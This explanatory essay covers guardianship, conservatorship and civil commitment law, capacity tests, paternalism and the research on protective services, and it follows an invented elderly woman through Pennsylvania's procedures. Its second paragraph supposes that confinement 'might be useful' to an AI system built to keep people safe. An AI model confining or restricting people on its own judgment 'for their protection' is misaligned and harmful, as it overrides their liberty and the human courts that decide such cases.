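# Guardianship, conservatorship and involuntary commitment as precedents for protective confinement

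## What guardianship, conservatorship and commitment are

Guardianship, conservatorship and civil commitment are legal procedures for restricting an adult who has committed no crime, usually for that adult's own protection. In a guardianship, a court gives one person authority over another adult's personal decisions, such as where to live and which medical treatment to accept. In most US states, a conservatorship gives one person control of another adult's money and property. In civil commitment, a court orders confinement or treatment for mental disorder outside the criminal law. Civil commitment often follows an emergency hold, a short detention for psychiatric evaluation that a doctor, police officer or other authorised person can begin before any court hearing.

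People who study AI safety have a practical interest in how these procedures have worked, because confinement might be useful to an AI system built to keep people safe or to preserve what they are able to do. Guardians, doctors and judges have long held the power to confine people, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Parens patriae and police power

American law recognises two grounds on which a state may confine someone for mental illness. One is *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"), the state's power to care for people who cannot care for themselves. Testa and West, two physicians writing about involuntary hospitalisation, trace it to English common law. The other is the police power, the state's general power to protect the public from harm.

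Confinement "for your own safety" relies on parens patriae, the state's power to protect people who cannot look after their own interests, and it normally requires a finding that the person is unable to do so. Being in danger is not enough, which is why courts do not appoint guardians for mountaineers. The police power, which the state uses to protect the public, does not require this finding, so a health department can quarantine people who are capable of looking after themselves.

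In practice, parens patriae and the police power overlap. Rogers (2023), in *Involuntary Civil Commitment*, a legal overview for the US Congress, reports that states justified commitment mainly by parens patriae until the mid-1970s and relied more on the police power afterwards. Rogers also counts people who threaten only themselves under the police power, although protecting people from themselves does little for the public. In 2025, New York amended its commitment law so that a "substantial risk of harm" could include being unable to meet one's own needs for food, shelter or medical care. This is a parens patriae test, but the governor cited violent incidents on the subway when announcing the change, according to *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026).

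The protective power can also be used for someone else's convenience. Rogers recounts the case of Elizabeth Packard, who was sent to a state mental hospital in 1860 under an Illinois law that let husbands commit their wives without evidence of mental illness. After her release, she campaigned for court procedures to prevent wrongful commitment and won changes to the law in Illinois and three other states.

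### A report to adult protective services

Irene Novak, an invented example, is 80 and lives alone in a Pennsylvania row house. She forgets to eat and to take her pills. Some evenings she believes strangers are living in her attic, and twice this month she has left a gas burner lit. Her neighbour, who shares a wall with her, is worried for both of them.

The neighbour's mildest option is to telephone adult protective services, the public agencies that investigate abuse, neglect and exploitation of vulnerable adults. These agencies also routinely handle self-neglect. The Administration for Community Living's *Adult Protective Services* (2024), the first mandatory federal standards for the field, defines self-neglect as a serious risk of imminent harm that arises because an impairment leaves an adult unable to perform essential tasks, such as getting food and medical care or managing money.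 According to the Pennsylvania Department of Aging's *Older Adult Protective Services Annual Report*, self-neglect was the most common substantiated allegation in the state in 2024–25, at 51%.

The local Area Agency on Aging decides what to do with the call. According to the Pennsylvania Department of Aging's *Protective Services* page, a caseworker must see Irene within 24 hours if the agency classes the report as an emergency or a priority, and otherwise within 20 days. The 20-day limit looks too slow for the federal standards, which call for a response within seven days and which states must meet by May 2028. The caseworker might offer meal deliveries, a home aide or a doctor's appointment. Irene can refuse, because the Pennsylvania Code's *Section 15.91* allows the agency to provide protective services only to older adults who give informed consent. The legislature also declared in *35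 Pa. Stat. § 10225.102* that the purpose of the protective services law is not to restrict the liberty of incapacitated older people.

So Irene loses some privacy and little else, and the matter ends when the agency closes her case. But the federal standards also let an agency ask a court for emergency orders, including removal from the home, as a last resort to protect life and safety. An agency may also petition to become the person's guardian. The standards treat this as a conflict of interest and allow it only after the agency has considered every less restrictive alternative, and only if a court has instructed it to act or nobody else suitable is available.

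### An emergency hold

One night in January a police officer finds Irene on the pavement in her nightdress. She tells him that the people in the attic have poisoned her food and that she has not eaten for days.

Section 302 of Pennsylvania's Mental Health Procedures Act allows the officer to take her to a treatment facility without a warrant, based on what he has seen. Other routes take longer. A physician can certify that she needs an examination, or the neighbour can apply in writing to the county administrator, who can issue a warrant. Whichever way she arrives, a physician must examine her within two hours and decide, without a judge's involvement, whether she stays.

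The physician has to find that mental illness has made Irene a "clear and present danger" to herself or others. One way to show danger to herself is to show that within the past 30 days her behavior has shown she cannot feed, shelter or protect herself without help, and that without treatment she would probably die or suffer serious physical harm within another 30 days. The same Act says that being "senile" does not by itself count as mental illness, so memory loss alone would not justify holding her. Her delusion about the food might, though two careful doctors could disagree about it.

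The legal test for danger to others generally requires that Irene has inflicted or attempted serious bodily harm, or has made threats and acted on them, so the gas burner hardly counts towards it. If the hospital keeps her, it will record that she cannot look after herself, even if the neighbour acted out of fear of an explosion.

Irene cannot leave for up to 120 hours, and staff can begin treatment without her agreement. She also loses the right to possess firearms. She can still use a telephone, and the hospital must tell her why she is there and take reasonable steps to secure her house. The hospital must discharge her as soon as she no longer needs treatment, and at 120 hours at the latest, unless she agrees to stay or the hospital applies to keep her longer. Any later hold must be based on new behaviour.

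### Civil commitment

If the hospital does apply, Irene gets her first hearing. The court appoints a lawyer for her, and within 24 hours of the application a judge or a mental health review officer holds an informal conference, at the hospital if practicable. A physician explains why treatment should continue, and Irene or her lawyer can ask questions. The judge or review officer is not bound by the ordinary rules of evidence and may consider any information that seems reliable. They can extend her treatment by up to 20 days.

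After that, the county administrator or the hospital's director can petition for an order of up to 90 days. This second hearing looks more like a trial. Irene can cross-examine witnesses, refuse to testify, and have her own mental health expert, at public expense if she cannot afford one. "Any responsible party" may also ask the court to commit a person who is still living at home.

The three stages add up to about 115 days, and the court can then order further periods. To extend treatment, a petitioner must prove that the original conduct happened and that Irene's condition still makes her a danger, but does not have to show a new dangerous act. Her treatment team must re-examine her at least every 30 days, and the law forbids keeping her in treatment longer than necessary. The commitment ends when the team finds that she no longer needs it or when the order expires without renewal. A court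 can also order treatment in the community, under a separate test that Pennsylvania added in 2018.

### Guardianship of the person

Commitment is poorly suited to dementia. Medication may quiet Irene's delusions, but she will go home with the same failing memory, and her daughter, who lives two states away, may seek guardianship.

Anyone interested in Irene's welfare can petition, and a judge of Pennsylvania's orphans' court decides the case. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Decedents, Estates and Fiduciaries (20 Pa.C.S.)* (2023) requires that Irene receive notice in large type and simple language at least 20 days before the hearing. If she has no lawyer, the court must appoint one, whatever her means, and that lawyer must argue for what Irene says she wants, even if a different outcome might seem better for her. The judge needs clear and convincing evidence (a standard between "more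 likely than not" and "beyond a reasonable doubt") that she is incapacitated. The judge must also find that milder arrangements, such as a power of attorney or help from family, would not meet her needs.

An order can be limited to certain decisions, or it can be "plenary" and transfer every decision the law allows. These decisions can include residence, medical care, transportation, socialising, hobbies and work, according to Pennsylvania Courts' *Guardian of the Person Part 1* (2025), a training video for new guardians. Some choices, including sterilisation, electroconvulsive therapy and the withdrawal of life support, need separate court approval. An adult with a guardian still keeps some rights. *Reviewing State Laws that Protect the Rights of Adults with a Guardian* (Hurme, 2026) describes bills of rights, adopted by several states, that guarantee such things as communication with others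 and copies of the court papers.

In Pennsylvania, a guardian cannot admit Irene to a psychiatric hospital. Someone has to use an emergency hold or go through the commitment court. In North Carolina, according to the UNC School of Government's *Voluntary Admission of Incompetent Adults*, a guardian can sign the person in without a commitment petition, and the law counts the admission as voluntary.

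Even in Pennsylvania, the guardian can decide that Irene will live in a nursing home, and the training video advises guardians only to tell the court about a move within the state. The strictest procedure therefore applies to the psychiatric ward, where Irene might spend a few weeks, while her guardian can choose the home where she may spend the rest of her life. The guardian is supposed to choose as Irene would have chosen. The Office of Elder Justice in the Courts' *Pennsylvania Guardian Handbook* describes a similar case in which a nephew's aunt can no longer cook or bathe without help. Because she had always hoped to keep living independently, he should probably arrange help at home.

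In an emergency, a court can appoint a guardian of the person for 72 hours, and extend the appointment by up to 20 days, without a full hearing. An ordinary guardianship has no end date. The court must schedule a review within a year if the evidence suggests that the person's condition may change, but a judge may well expect that Irene's will not improve. Without that review, the guardianship continues until she dies or somebody asks the court to end it. At the hearing on that request, whoever wants the guardianship to continue has the burden of proof.

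### Conservatorship of the estate

Irene has also been posting cheques to a man who telephones about a lottery. Her daughter can use the same petition to ask for control of Irene's finances. Pennsylvania calls the person given that control a "guardian of the estate", and most other states say "conservator". The judge can give both jobs to one person or to different people.

The order takes away Irene's control of her income, savings and property. The conservator pays her bills and taxes and applies for her benefits. To guard against theft, the conservator must file an inventory of what she owns and an annual report. The court may also require a surety bond, a kind of insurance that repays her if the conservator makes mistakes or steals. An emergency order over money can last 30 days. A long-term one ends in the same ways as a guardianship of the person.

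A conservator has no formal authority over where Irene lives, but if someone else is her guardian of the person, the conservator can in effect decide whether she stays in her house, because the guardian can't use her money to pay for home aides.

### Other names, and where the evidence comes from

These terms mean different things in different places. In California, "conservatorship" covers both personal and financial authority over adults, and "guardianship" is for children. California's Lanterman-Petris-Short (LPS) Act of 1967 also provides a conservatorship for people who cannot meet their basic needs because of a mental disorder. An LPS conservator can have the power to place the person in a locked psychiatric facility, so one order can grant powers that Pennsylvania divides between guardianship and commitment.

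| | Pennsylvania | California | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency hold | "302" | "5150" | Detention under section 4 or section 136 |
| Civil commitment | Orders under sections 303 and 304 | 14-day certification ("5250"); LPS conservatorship | "Sectioning" under section 2 or section 3 |
| Authority over personal decisions | Guardian of the person | Conservator of the person | Personal welfare deputy (uncommon) |
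| Authority over money | Guardian of the estate | Conservator of the estate | Property and affairs deputy |

"Sectioning" is named after the sections of England's Mental Health Act 1983. A specially approved professional, usually a social worker, applies to the hospital with the recommendations of two doctors. No court has to approve this first, though the patient can appeal to a tribunal. "Deprivation of liberty" is covered by a different law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005, and would matter more to Irene. If an English care home keeps a resident who lacks capacity under constant supervision and does not let her leave, the home needs formal authorisation for the confinement itself, normally from the local council. In Pennsylvania, the guardian's decision about where she lives can be enough to authorise the confinement.

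Most of the research on how these regimes work comes from the United States, and some of it will not apply elsewhere. A study of how American judges run commitment hearings has little bearing on a country where doctors and social workers make the first decision. Shortages also affect American results. *The Pendulum Swings* cites a 2020 state audit of California's system, which found that people under LPS orders waited an average of 345 days for a state hospital bed. Poor outcomes after such a wait may be due to the delay as much as to the commitment. The American data are also very incomplete. The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment* reports that most states lack even basic information on how many adults have guardians, and its national total of 1.3 million open cases is an estimate from 2016.

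## Decision-making capacity, self-neglect and the right to take risks

Irene's neighbour, her daughter and the hospital physician would probably all justify restricting her in the same way. Set out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. Irene cannot make this decision for herself.
2. If nobody steps in, she will come to serious harm.
3. The restriction will prevent that harm.
4. The restriction will cost Irene less than the harm would.

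Premises 2 to 4 amount to a rough calculation. Let p be the chance of the harm if she stays free and q the chance if somebody restricts her. Let H be how bad the harm would be for her, and C how bad the restriction would be. The restriction is worth it to her only if

(p − q) × H > C

Suppose Irene has a 10% chance of a serious injury over the next year at home, and a 4% chance in a nursing home, where people also fall. Moving her removes six percentage points of risk, so the move makes sense only if the injury would be at least about 17 times as bad for her as a year in the nursing home, as some injuries are. These figures are invented, and a real guardian would struggle to find better ones, but anyone who considers only her chance of injury at home will overstate the case for moving her.

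Premise 1 determines whose view of H and C counts. If Irene can make the decision, her view counts, and others may argue with her but not overrule her. Courts likewise leave mountaineers alone, even though the calculation might favour keeping them at home.

### Soft and hard paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of leaving capable adults alone, John Stuart Mill argued that an adult's own good is not a sufficient reason for society to use force against them. But he thought an official may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and turn him back if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, the official should warn him and then let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

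The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg built a theory on this exception, most fully in *Harm to Self* (1986). Under soft paternalism, the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their choice is substantially involuntary, or long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also lets the state override a voluntary choice for the person's own good. A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets for their own good is hard paternalism, since most riders know what a crash can do.

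Capacity laws are soft paternalism, at least as written. An emergency hold can be too, and the officer who finds Irene in the snow in her nightdress is in much the same position as Mill's official. But Mill's official needs about a minute, whereas a Pennsylvania hospital can hold her for up to 120 hours. If the staff are satisfied by the second morning that Irene understands her situation and wants to go home, Feinberg's reason for holding her no longer applies.

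Soft paternalists face a difficulty because almost any choice looks less than fully voluntary when examined closely. People make decisions when they are tired, frightened or badly informed. Feinberg therefore asked only that a choice be voluntary enough, and he required a higher degree of voluntariness where the risk was greater or the harm irreversible. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar sliding scale for medical patients in *Deciding for Others* (1989).

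Critics of the sliding scale, including the philosopher Mark Wicclair, point out that if refusing an operation is much riskier than having it, a patient could be capable of accepting the operation but incapable of refusing it, with the same understanding. Defenders can accept this because they treat capacity as a judgement about whether to leave a decision with the patient, which naturally depends on the stakes. The critics see capacity as a fact about how someone thinks, and believe a doctor who is worried about the outcome should make that argument openly. They seem right at least that a standard that rises with the doctor's worry can allow hard paternalism without anyone having to defend it.

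### Testing capacity

The Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, compared three kinds of capacity test in its 1995 report *Mental Incapacity*. A status test relies on a person's category, and would find Irene unable to decide because she has dementia. An outcome test judges the choice itself, and would find her unable to decide if staying in that house seemed senseless. A functional test looks at how she makes this particular decision at the time she has to make it. The Commission recommended the functional test, and Parliament adopted it in the Mental Capacity Act 2005.

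Status tests, which infer capacity from a category such as age or diagnosis, are predictable and easy to apply, and the law still uses them for children. They are a poor guide to adults with mental illness. In the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, published in 1995, the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum tested how well hospital patients understood and reasoned about treatment. About half of the patients with schizophrenia and about three-quarters of those with depression performed adequately on every measure. Outcome tests, which judge capacity by the decision a person reaches, leave a capable person no way to disagree with the assessor.

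Appelbaum and Grisso had described the abilities that matter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1988, and American clinicians still work from their list. If the question is whether Irene can decide to go on living alone with a gas stove, the four abilities look like this:

- Communicating a choice. Irene can tell the assessor what she wants, and her answer does not change every few minutes.
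- Understanding. She can explain in her own words what unburned gas can do and what a home aide would do for her.
- Appreciation. She accepts that the danger applies to her, because she has left the burner lit and may do it again.
- Reasoning. She can compare staying, moving and accepting help in the light of what she cares about.

She might have the capacity to make decisions about the stove but not about the lottery cheques. A functional assessor therefore asks about one decision at a time. A plenary guardianship covers every decision at once, so it is hard to reconcile with the functional test.

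Legal Action Group's *An overview of the Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives a slightly different list for England: a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Irene needs to retain the information only long enough to decide, so forgetting the conversation by the next day does not count against her. Appreciation is not on the list, but English judges usually treat it as part of weighing. An inability to do any of these things amounts to incapacity only if it results from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain.

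The Act begins with principles that bind anyone who uses it. An assessor must presume that Irene has capacity, and must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as incapable. Supported decision-making, in which chosen helpers assist someone who keeps the legal right to decide, rests on the same idea. The assessor also may not treat her as incapable "merely because [she] makes an unwise decision", in the wording Legal Action Group reproduce. A bad choice cannot prove incapacity, but it can be a good reason to look into it. For example, a social worker ought to ask why a woman who has been careful with money all her life has started posting cheques to a stranger.

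Pennsylvania's guardianship statute combines two of the tests. A judge must find that Irene's ability to take in and evaluate information and communicate decisions is impaired, and that this impairment leaves her unable to fully manage her money or meet essential needs for health and safety. Requiring both findings should protect her better than requiring only one, but a judge who has seen photographs of the kitchen may infer the impairment from her failure to meet those needs.

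### Re C, anorexia and the problem of insight

In *Re C* (1994), an English High Court case, the functional test produced a result that neither of its rival tests would have. C was 68, had paranoid schizophrenia and was a patient at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. He developed gangrene in his foot. A surgeon put his chance of survival at about 15% without a below-knee amputation, which C refused. C also believed that he had pursued an international career in medicine and had never lost a patient.

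Mr Justice Thorpe asked whether C could take in and retain the information about treatment, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. He decided that C could, and barred the hospital from amputating without C's written consent. By then more limited treatment had averted the immediate danger, and C survived with his leg. Whether the ruling was correct does not depend on his survival. The debatable step is belief. A man who thinks he is a brilliant doctor may well overrate his own chances, but the judge was not satisfied that C's illness had stopped him from understanding what he was refusing.

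Anorexia is a harder case because a patient can pass a capacity test and still seem to be deciding under the influence of the illness. Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed ten young female patients in a 2003 study and found that they did well on a standard test of the abilities Appelbaum and Grisso identified. Some nevertheless cared more about being thin than about staying alive. They could reason well enough, but from a value they might not have held without the illness.

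One response is to add a check on where a patient's values come from. This suits anorexia, because patients can often remember caring about other things, but it is dangerous because an assessor can describe almost any unwelcome value as a symptom. English judges have instead stretched the meaning of "weighing". In *A Local Authority v E* (2012), Mr Justice Peter Jackson held that a woman's fear of gaining weight left her unable to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating, and he authorised doctors to feed her by force. Two years later, Mr Justice Cobb found that Ms X, another woman with anorexia, also lacked capacity to decide about treatment, but he declined to authorise forced feeding because he did not think it was in her interests. Premise 1 was true of both women, and the judges reached different results because of premises 3 and 4.

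For someone like Irene, the usual difficulty is "lack of insight". When Irene refuses help, the social worker takes the refusal as a sign that Irene does not recognise her problems, concludes that she cannot weigh the decision, and sets the refusal aside. If Irene had accepted, probably nobody would have assessed her. An assessor who reasons this way is again applying an outcome test, because the finding of incapacity depends on what Irene decided.

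But people with dementia can lose awareness of their own condition. If Irene looks at a scorched pan and insists that she never cooks, she is denying a fact that anyone can check, which is good evidence of incapacity. If she admits she burned the pan but would still rather take her chances at home, she is disagreeing about what matters, and that isn't good evidence of incapacity. An assessor can guard against treating refusal itself as proof of incapacity by writing down, before the interview, how this person might explain a refusal if she had capacity.

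*CC v KK* (2012) was an English case about KK, an 82-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and dementia who wanted to leave a nursing home for her bungalow. The professionals who gave evidence thought she lacked capacity. Mr Justice Baker disagreed, and warned that assessors who want to keep a person safe may let that wish influence their judgment of what the person is able to decide. He also criticised the local council for expecting KK to weigh up going home without first showing her what care she could have there.

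### Self-neglect

Self-neglect brings these problems together, partly because people define it in incompatible ways. The federal definition covers only people whom an impairment prevents from looking after themselves. *Development of a Conceptual Framework for Severe Self-Neglect* uses a wider definition, "inability or refusal" to meet one's basic needs as societal norms define them. A man who can clean his house and prefers not to is self-neglecting on the second definition only, and that definition is close to an outcome test. (Commitment law has its own version, grave disability, which requires a mental disorder.)

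Most cases start with a call to a hotline run by adult protective services. The Administration for Community Living's *Adult Maltreatment Report 2023* contains the latest national figures, which cover the year to September 2023. Professionals such as nurses and police officers were a source of the allegation in 57% of investigations, relatives in 14%, and the adults themselves in under 5%. A hotline worker checks that the programme covers the adult. An investigator then visits, deals with any emergency, and looks at the person's health, finances, home and sources of support. The investigator decides whether the allegation is true under state law and may propose services. The person can decline them, as Irene could, unless a court has intervened. The median case lasts 43 days.

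Agencies received 1,531,766 reports that year and accepted 58% of them for investigation. Self-neglect was an allegation in 51.5% of investigations. The federal figures do not break down the rejected reports, so self-neglect's share of all reports could be higher or lower. Investigators confirmed at least one allegation for 303,338 people. Of these, 197,956 (65%) had confirmed self-neglect, more than all the other categories combined.

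Part of the reason is that investigators confirm self-neglect more readily than anything else. They upheld 46% of these allegations, compared with 21% for physical abuse and 15% for financial exploitation. An investigator can see an empty refrigerator, but a theft by a nephew may leave only two conflicting accounts. The standard of proof is also low. Two-thirds of programmes require only that an allegation be more likely true than not, and six states have no defined standard.

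None of this establishes premise 1. In the 25 states that supplied the information, agencies recorded a cognitive disability for 16% of people with confirmed self-neglect. The true figure must be higher, since disability status was unknown for another 44%. But an investigator can confirm self-neglect without finding that the person lacks the capacity to decide, so a court would still have to determine capacity separately.

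The agency's involvement does not reliably solve the problem either. In the 25 states that supplied figures on earlier reports, 41% of people with confirmed self-neglect had been reported before. In Pennsylvania, the figure for all types of confirmed maltreatment was 56%. A repeat report can mean that the first visit failed, or only that neighbours are attentive. *Elder Self-Neglect* (2025), a research brief from the National Center on Elder Abuse, ranks self-neglect as the agencies' top concern for recurrence and calls the chances of resolving it limited and largely inadequate.

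The evidence for premise 2, that serious harm will follow, is stronger. XinQi Dong and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2009) studied 9,318 older Chicago residents, 1,544 of whom had been reported to the authorities for self-neglect. After adjusting for health and circumstances, they found that these people died at nearly six times the rate of others in the first year after a report, and at nearly twice the rate after that. *Development of a Conceptual Framework for Severe Self-Neglect* cites other studies that put the increase at two to two and a half times. Self-neglect may also expose people to mistreatment by others. *Self-Neglect Co-Occurs With and Is a Risk Factor for Elder Mistreatment* (Lewis, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) found in data from Maine that the two often occur together.

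It is unclear how much of the extra mortality self-neglect causes, because someone who is already dying may stop washing and cooking, and a visitor may then report it. The sharp fall in the death ratio after the first year fits that explanation, although Dong and colleagues found higher mortality even among people whose mental and physical functioning was relatively good. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the Chicago study suggests that p is high. It cannot show how much lower q would be, because the researchers did not compare people who were restricted with similar people who were left alone.

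People reported to adult protective services often enter a nursing home. *Adult protective service use and nursing home placement* (2002) drew on a cohort of 2,812 people aged 65 or over in New Haven, Connecticut. Of those whom protective services saw for self-neglect, 69% entered a nursing home, compared with 32% of those who had no contact with the agency. The gap remained large after the researchers allowed for illness, disability and social circumstances, but they could not rule out that the people whom neighbours report are in worse condition than survey data show.

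### The Cleveland experiment

Randomly assigning people to protective services avoids that problem, and a team in Cleveland did so in the 1960s. Margaret Blenkner, Martin Bloom and Margaret Nielsen, of the Benjamin Rose Institute, published their results in 1971. *Is casework effective?*, Fischer's sceptical 1973 review of trials in social work, describes the design. The participants were 164 older people living outside institutions, all of them mentally impaired and having difficulty looking after themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a year of intensive help from experienced caseworkers, with instructions to do "whatever is necessary". The caseworkers averaged about 32 contacts per case. The other 88 participants received whatever the city's agencies ordinarily provided.

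By most measures, the intensive service made no significant difference. The treated group had better physical surroundings and practical assistance, and the people around them were under less strain. But as Fischer explains, most of these gains arose because more of the treated group had entered institutions. After five years, the treated group had significantly higher rates of institutionalization and death. The project's staff had already begun to wonder whether intensive service speeds up decline.

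Moving frail people may have shortened their lives, but this is unlikely to be the full explanation. *The Survival of the Chronically-Ill Elderly as a Function of Home Care* (Hedrick, 1982) reports that even among participants who had spent time in a nursing home, the treated group died at a higher rate than the controls.

Raymond Berger and Irving Piliavin disputed the result in 1976. They reanalysed the data and argued that, despite random assignment, the treated group had been older and more impaired at the start. Once they adjusted for this, the difference in deaths was no longer statistically significant. Fischer and a colleague, Walter Hudson, defended the original reading. The objection is serious because chance imbalances are common in a trial of 164 people. But adjusting after the results are known also has a weakness, because an analyst can choose which differences to adjust for.

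Other trials count against the idea that caseworkers caused their clients' deaths. Hedrick reviewed 14 comparisons of community services for older people, including Cleveland. Mortality was lower among recipients in six, not significantly different in seven, and higher only in Cleveland, where the difference did not become significant until the third year. But most of these services provided nurses or home aides for the chronically ill, so they are only loosely comparable to Cleveland's.

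The finding on institutions is easier to believe. The caseworkers had a broad mandate and time to arrange admissions, and the New Haven cohort also supports it, although a frailer treated group could explain some of the Cleveland difference. Home visiting alone does not seem to have this effect. *Preventive Home Visits for Mortality, Morbidity, and Institutionalization in Older Adults* pooled 26 trials with 16,264 participants and found almost identical rates of admission with and without visits (risk ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.88 to 1.18). The visitors in those trials saw older people in general, rather than people already described to them as unable to cope.

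Under an early model of protective services, safety came before freedom, and decisions were expected to pass to a guardian. According to the National Academies' *Elderly and Dependent Adult Victim Services*, interest in such services fell in the early 1970s, partly because of the Cleveland results and partly because lawyers had begun to object that they conflicted with individual rights.

The same institute has since tested a gentler approach. In *Evaluating an Intervention to Prevent Self-Neglect in Vulnerable Adult Healthcare Patients*, Rose, Ejaz and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 19 primary care clinics in Texas, with 480 participating patients, to four months of intensive case management or usual care. A summary from NAPSA (2024), the national association for adult protective services, reports that among the more disabled patients, those who received case management had fewer depressive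 symptoms than those who did not. The benefit was modest, and all the patients had agreed to take part.

The Cleveland trial therefore leaves premise 3 with little support. A trial of that size could have missed a moderate benefit, and hospitals and nursing homes have changed greatly since the 1960s. But the trial did not show that capable, well-staffed caseworkers who were free to do whatever they thought necessary kept their clients alive longer.

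### The dignity of risk

Robert Perske attacked premise 4, the claim that the restriction does less damage than the harm it prevents. He worked with people with intellectual disabilities in the United States and had seen Scandinavian services that let such people travel, work and use machinery much as others did. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972; the title uses the ordinary term of its time), he argued that ordinary life involves risk, that people develop by facing it, and that carers who remove every danger also take away part of a person's dignity. His argument increases C in the calculation above, because he thought the loss of liberty, which carers tend to count as an inconvenience, could be a serious injury in itself.

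Perske goes further than Mill, who was defending adults in full possession of their faculties. Many of the people Perske was writing about would fail a capacity test for some decisions, and he thought they too should be allowed to make mistakes. So the dignity of risk still matters after a court has found that Irene cannot decide where to live. Her guardian should consider what she would lose by never again walking to the shop on her own, even if she cannot explain the danger of the road.

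Critics reply that the phrase can excuse neglect. An understaffed agency has a motive to record a refusal as a lifestyle choice and close the case. In 2015, Suzy Braye, David Orr and Michael Preston-Shoot published an analysis of 40 English serious case reviews involving self-neglect. Local authorities commission these reviews after a death or serious harm, so they show failures rather than typical practice. A recurring criticism was that staff had accepted a refusal without exploring it, or had assumed capacity without properly assessing it.

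The reply is right about those cases, but it does not defeat Perske's argument, because in them the staff had not established that the person was choosing the risk. Somebody who refuses help after several visits, knowing what it would involve, has made a choice that others can respect, while somebody who says "I'm fine" through a closed door may not have. The offer also has to be worth accepting. If the agency offers Irene only a nursing home, her refusal shows that she does not want a nursing home, but very little about whether she would object to a stove that turns itself off.

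## Grounds for commitment: need for treatment, dangerousness and grave disability

A judge who hears a guardianship petition about Irene has to decide whether she can make her own decisions. In most US states, a judge who hears a commitment petition does not. That judge decides whether Irene has a mental disorder and whether, because of it, she fits one of the grounds in the state's statute. Statutes use three main grounds, in various combinations:

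- Need for treatment. The person has a serious mental disorder, hospital treatment would probably help, and the person refuses it or cannot agree to it. Nobody has to show that harm is near.
- Dangerousness. The disorder makes the person likely to injure themselves or someone else. Many statutes require evidence of a recent attempt or threat.
- Grave disability. The disorder leaves the person unable to meet basic needs such as food, shelter or medical care.

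Suppose that in December, a month before the officer found her, Irene already believed there were strangers in the attic and refused medication, but ate the meals her neighbour brought. The table compares Irene in December with Irene in January and with two invented men.

| | Need for treatment | Dangerousness | Grave disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene in December | Yes | No | No |
| Irene in January, outdoors in her nightdress after days without food | Yes | Not to others | Yes |
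| A depressed man who has attempted suicide but holds a job and keeps house | Yes | Yes, to himself | No |
| A man who threatens his neighbours and has a disorder that no known treatment helps | No | Yes, to others | No |

In practice, the boundaries between these grounds vary. Pennsylvania has no separate ground of grave disability, but its definition of danger to oneself covers much the same people, so Irene in January counts as dangerous to herself there. Staff also have some choice about which ground to use. *Empirical Analyses of Civil Commitment* (1977), a commentary on early research into California's law, notes that the sociologist Carol Warren found the stated ground varied substantially with the stage a case had reached.

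### From need to danger

Until the late 1960s, most states let doctors and judges commit people because they needed care. California ended this practice with the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act of 1967, which let staff hold someone only if a mental disorder made the person a danger to themselves or others, or unable to provide for their own food, clothing or shelter. The act also set time limits, which the California State Auditor's *Lanterman-Petris-Short Act* (2020) gives as 72 hours for a first hold, generally up to 14 days for an extended one, and up to a year for a conservatorship. Other states copied the model.

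Several groups wanted this change for different reasons. Civil rights lawyers thought that people who had committed no crime should have at least the protections of people accused of one. New drugs allowed some patients to live outside hospital, and state officials wanted to spend less on institutions that were overcrowded and often offered little treatment. The lack of treatment badly weakened the need-for-treatment ground, because a state cannot justify confining people for treatment it does not provide.

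In *Lessard v. Schmidt* (1972), a federal court took the argument furthest. Police in Wisconsin had taken Alberta Lessard to a mental health centre, and a judge had extended her detention based on the officers' statements, without notifying her. The court struck down the state's procedures. It allowed commitment only where there was an extreme likelihood that the person would do immediate harm to themselves or others, and it required evidence of a recent act, attempt or threat. It also gave people facing commitment most of the protections of a criminal defendant, and required the state to show that nothing less restrictive would do. The decision bound only Wisconsin, but lawyers elsewhere used it as a template.

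### What the Supreme Court decided in *Donaldson*

Kenneth Donaldson's father thought his son had delusions, and in 1957 a Florida county judge committed Donaldson to the state hospital at Chattahoochee, where he stayed for nearly 15 years. The U.S. Supreme Court's *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975) summarizes the evidence a jury later heard. Donaldson had never hurt anyone or seemed suicidal, and he had supported himself for some 14 years before his commitment. In 1963 a halfway house offered to take him, but the hospital's superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, replied that he could go only to his parents. Donaldson was 55, and O'Connor knew that Donaldson's parents were too old and infirm to look after him. A college friend asked four times between 1964 and 1968 to take responsibility for him, and O'Connor refused each time.

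O'Connor described Donaldson's care as "milieu therapy", which hospital witnesses conceded meant, in this case, living in a mental hospital. For long periods Donaldson was kept in a room with 60 patients, many of them there under criminal commitments. At trial O'Connor said he had believed that Donaldson could not have adjusted to life outside, but could not remember why he had believed this. Donaldson took a responsible job in hotel administration as soon as he was released.

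The jury awarded him $38,500. The Supreme Court agreed unanimously that O'Connor had violated his right to liberty, though it sent the question of damages back to the lower court. Its central sentence begins: "a State cannot constitutionally confine without more a nondangerous individual". The rest of the sentence limits the rule to people who can survive safely in freedom, by themselves or with the help of willing and responsible relatives or friends. So the holding forbids confinement when three things are all true:

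1. The person is not dangerous.
2. The person can live safely outside, alone or with help.
3. The state offers nothing beyond custody. This is the usual reading of "without more".

The Court expressly left open whether a state may confine a harmless person for treatment. *Constitutional Law—Due Process—Civil Commitment*, Burnstein's law review note on the decision, likewise limits the holding to hospitals that provide only custodial care. Lawyers and psychiatrists often shorten the holding to a broader rule that commitment requires mental illness and dangerousness, as *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* does.

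In a footnote, the Court narrowed the holding further by observing that someone with no inclination to hurt himself is still literally "dangerous to himself" if he cannot avoid the hazards of freedom even with help from family or friends. Irene may well fit that description in January, in which case a state could hold her without violating *Donaldson*. She did not fit it in December, because her neighbour was feeding her. A state that merely locked her up then would have violated the Constitution. If it had also treated her, the case would have raised the question the justices declined to answer.

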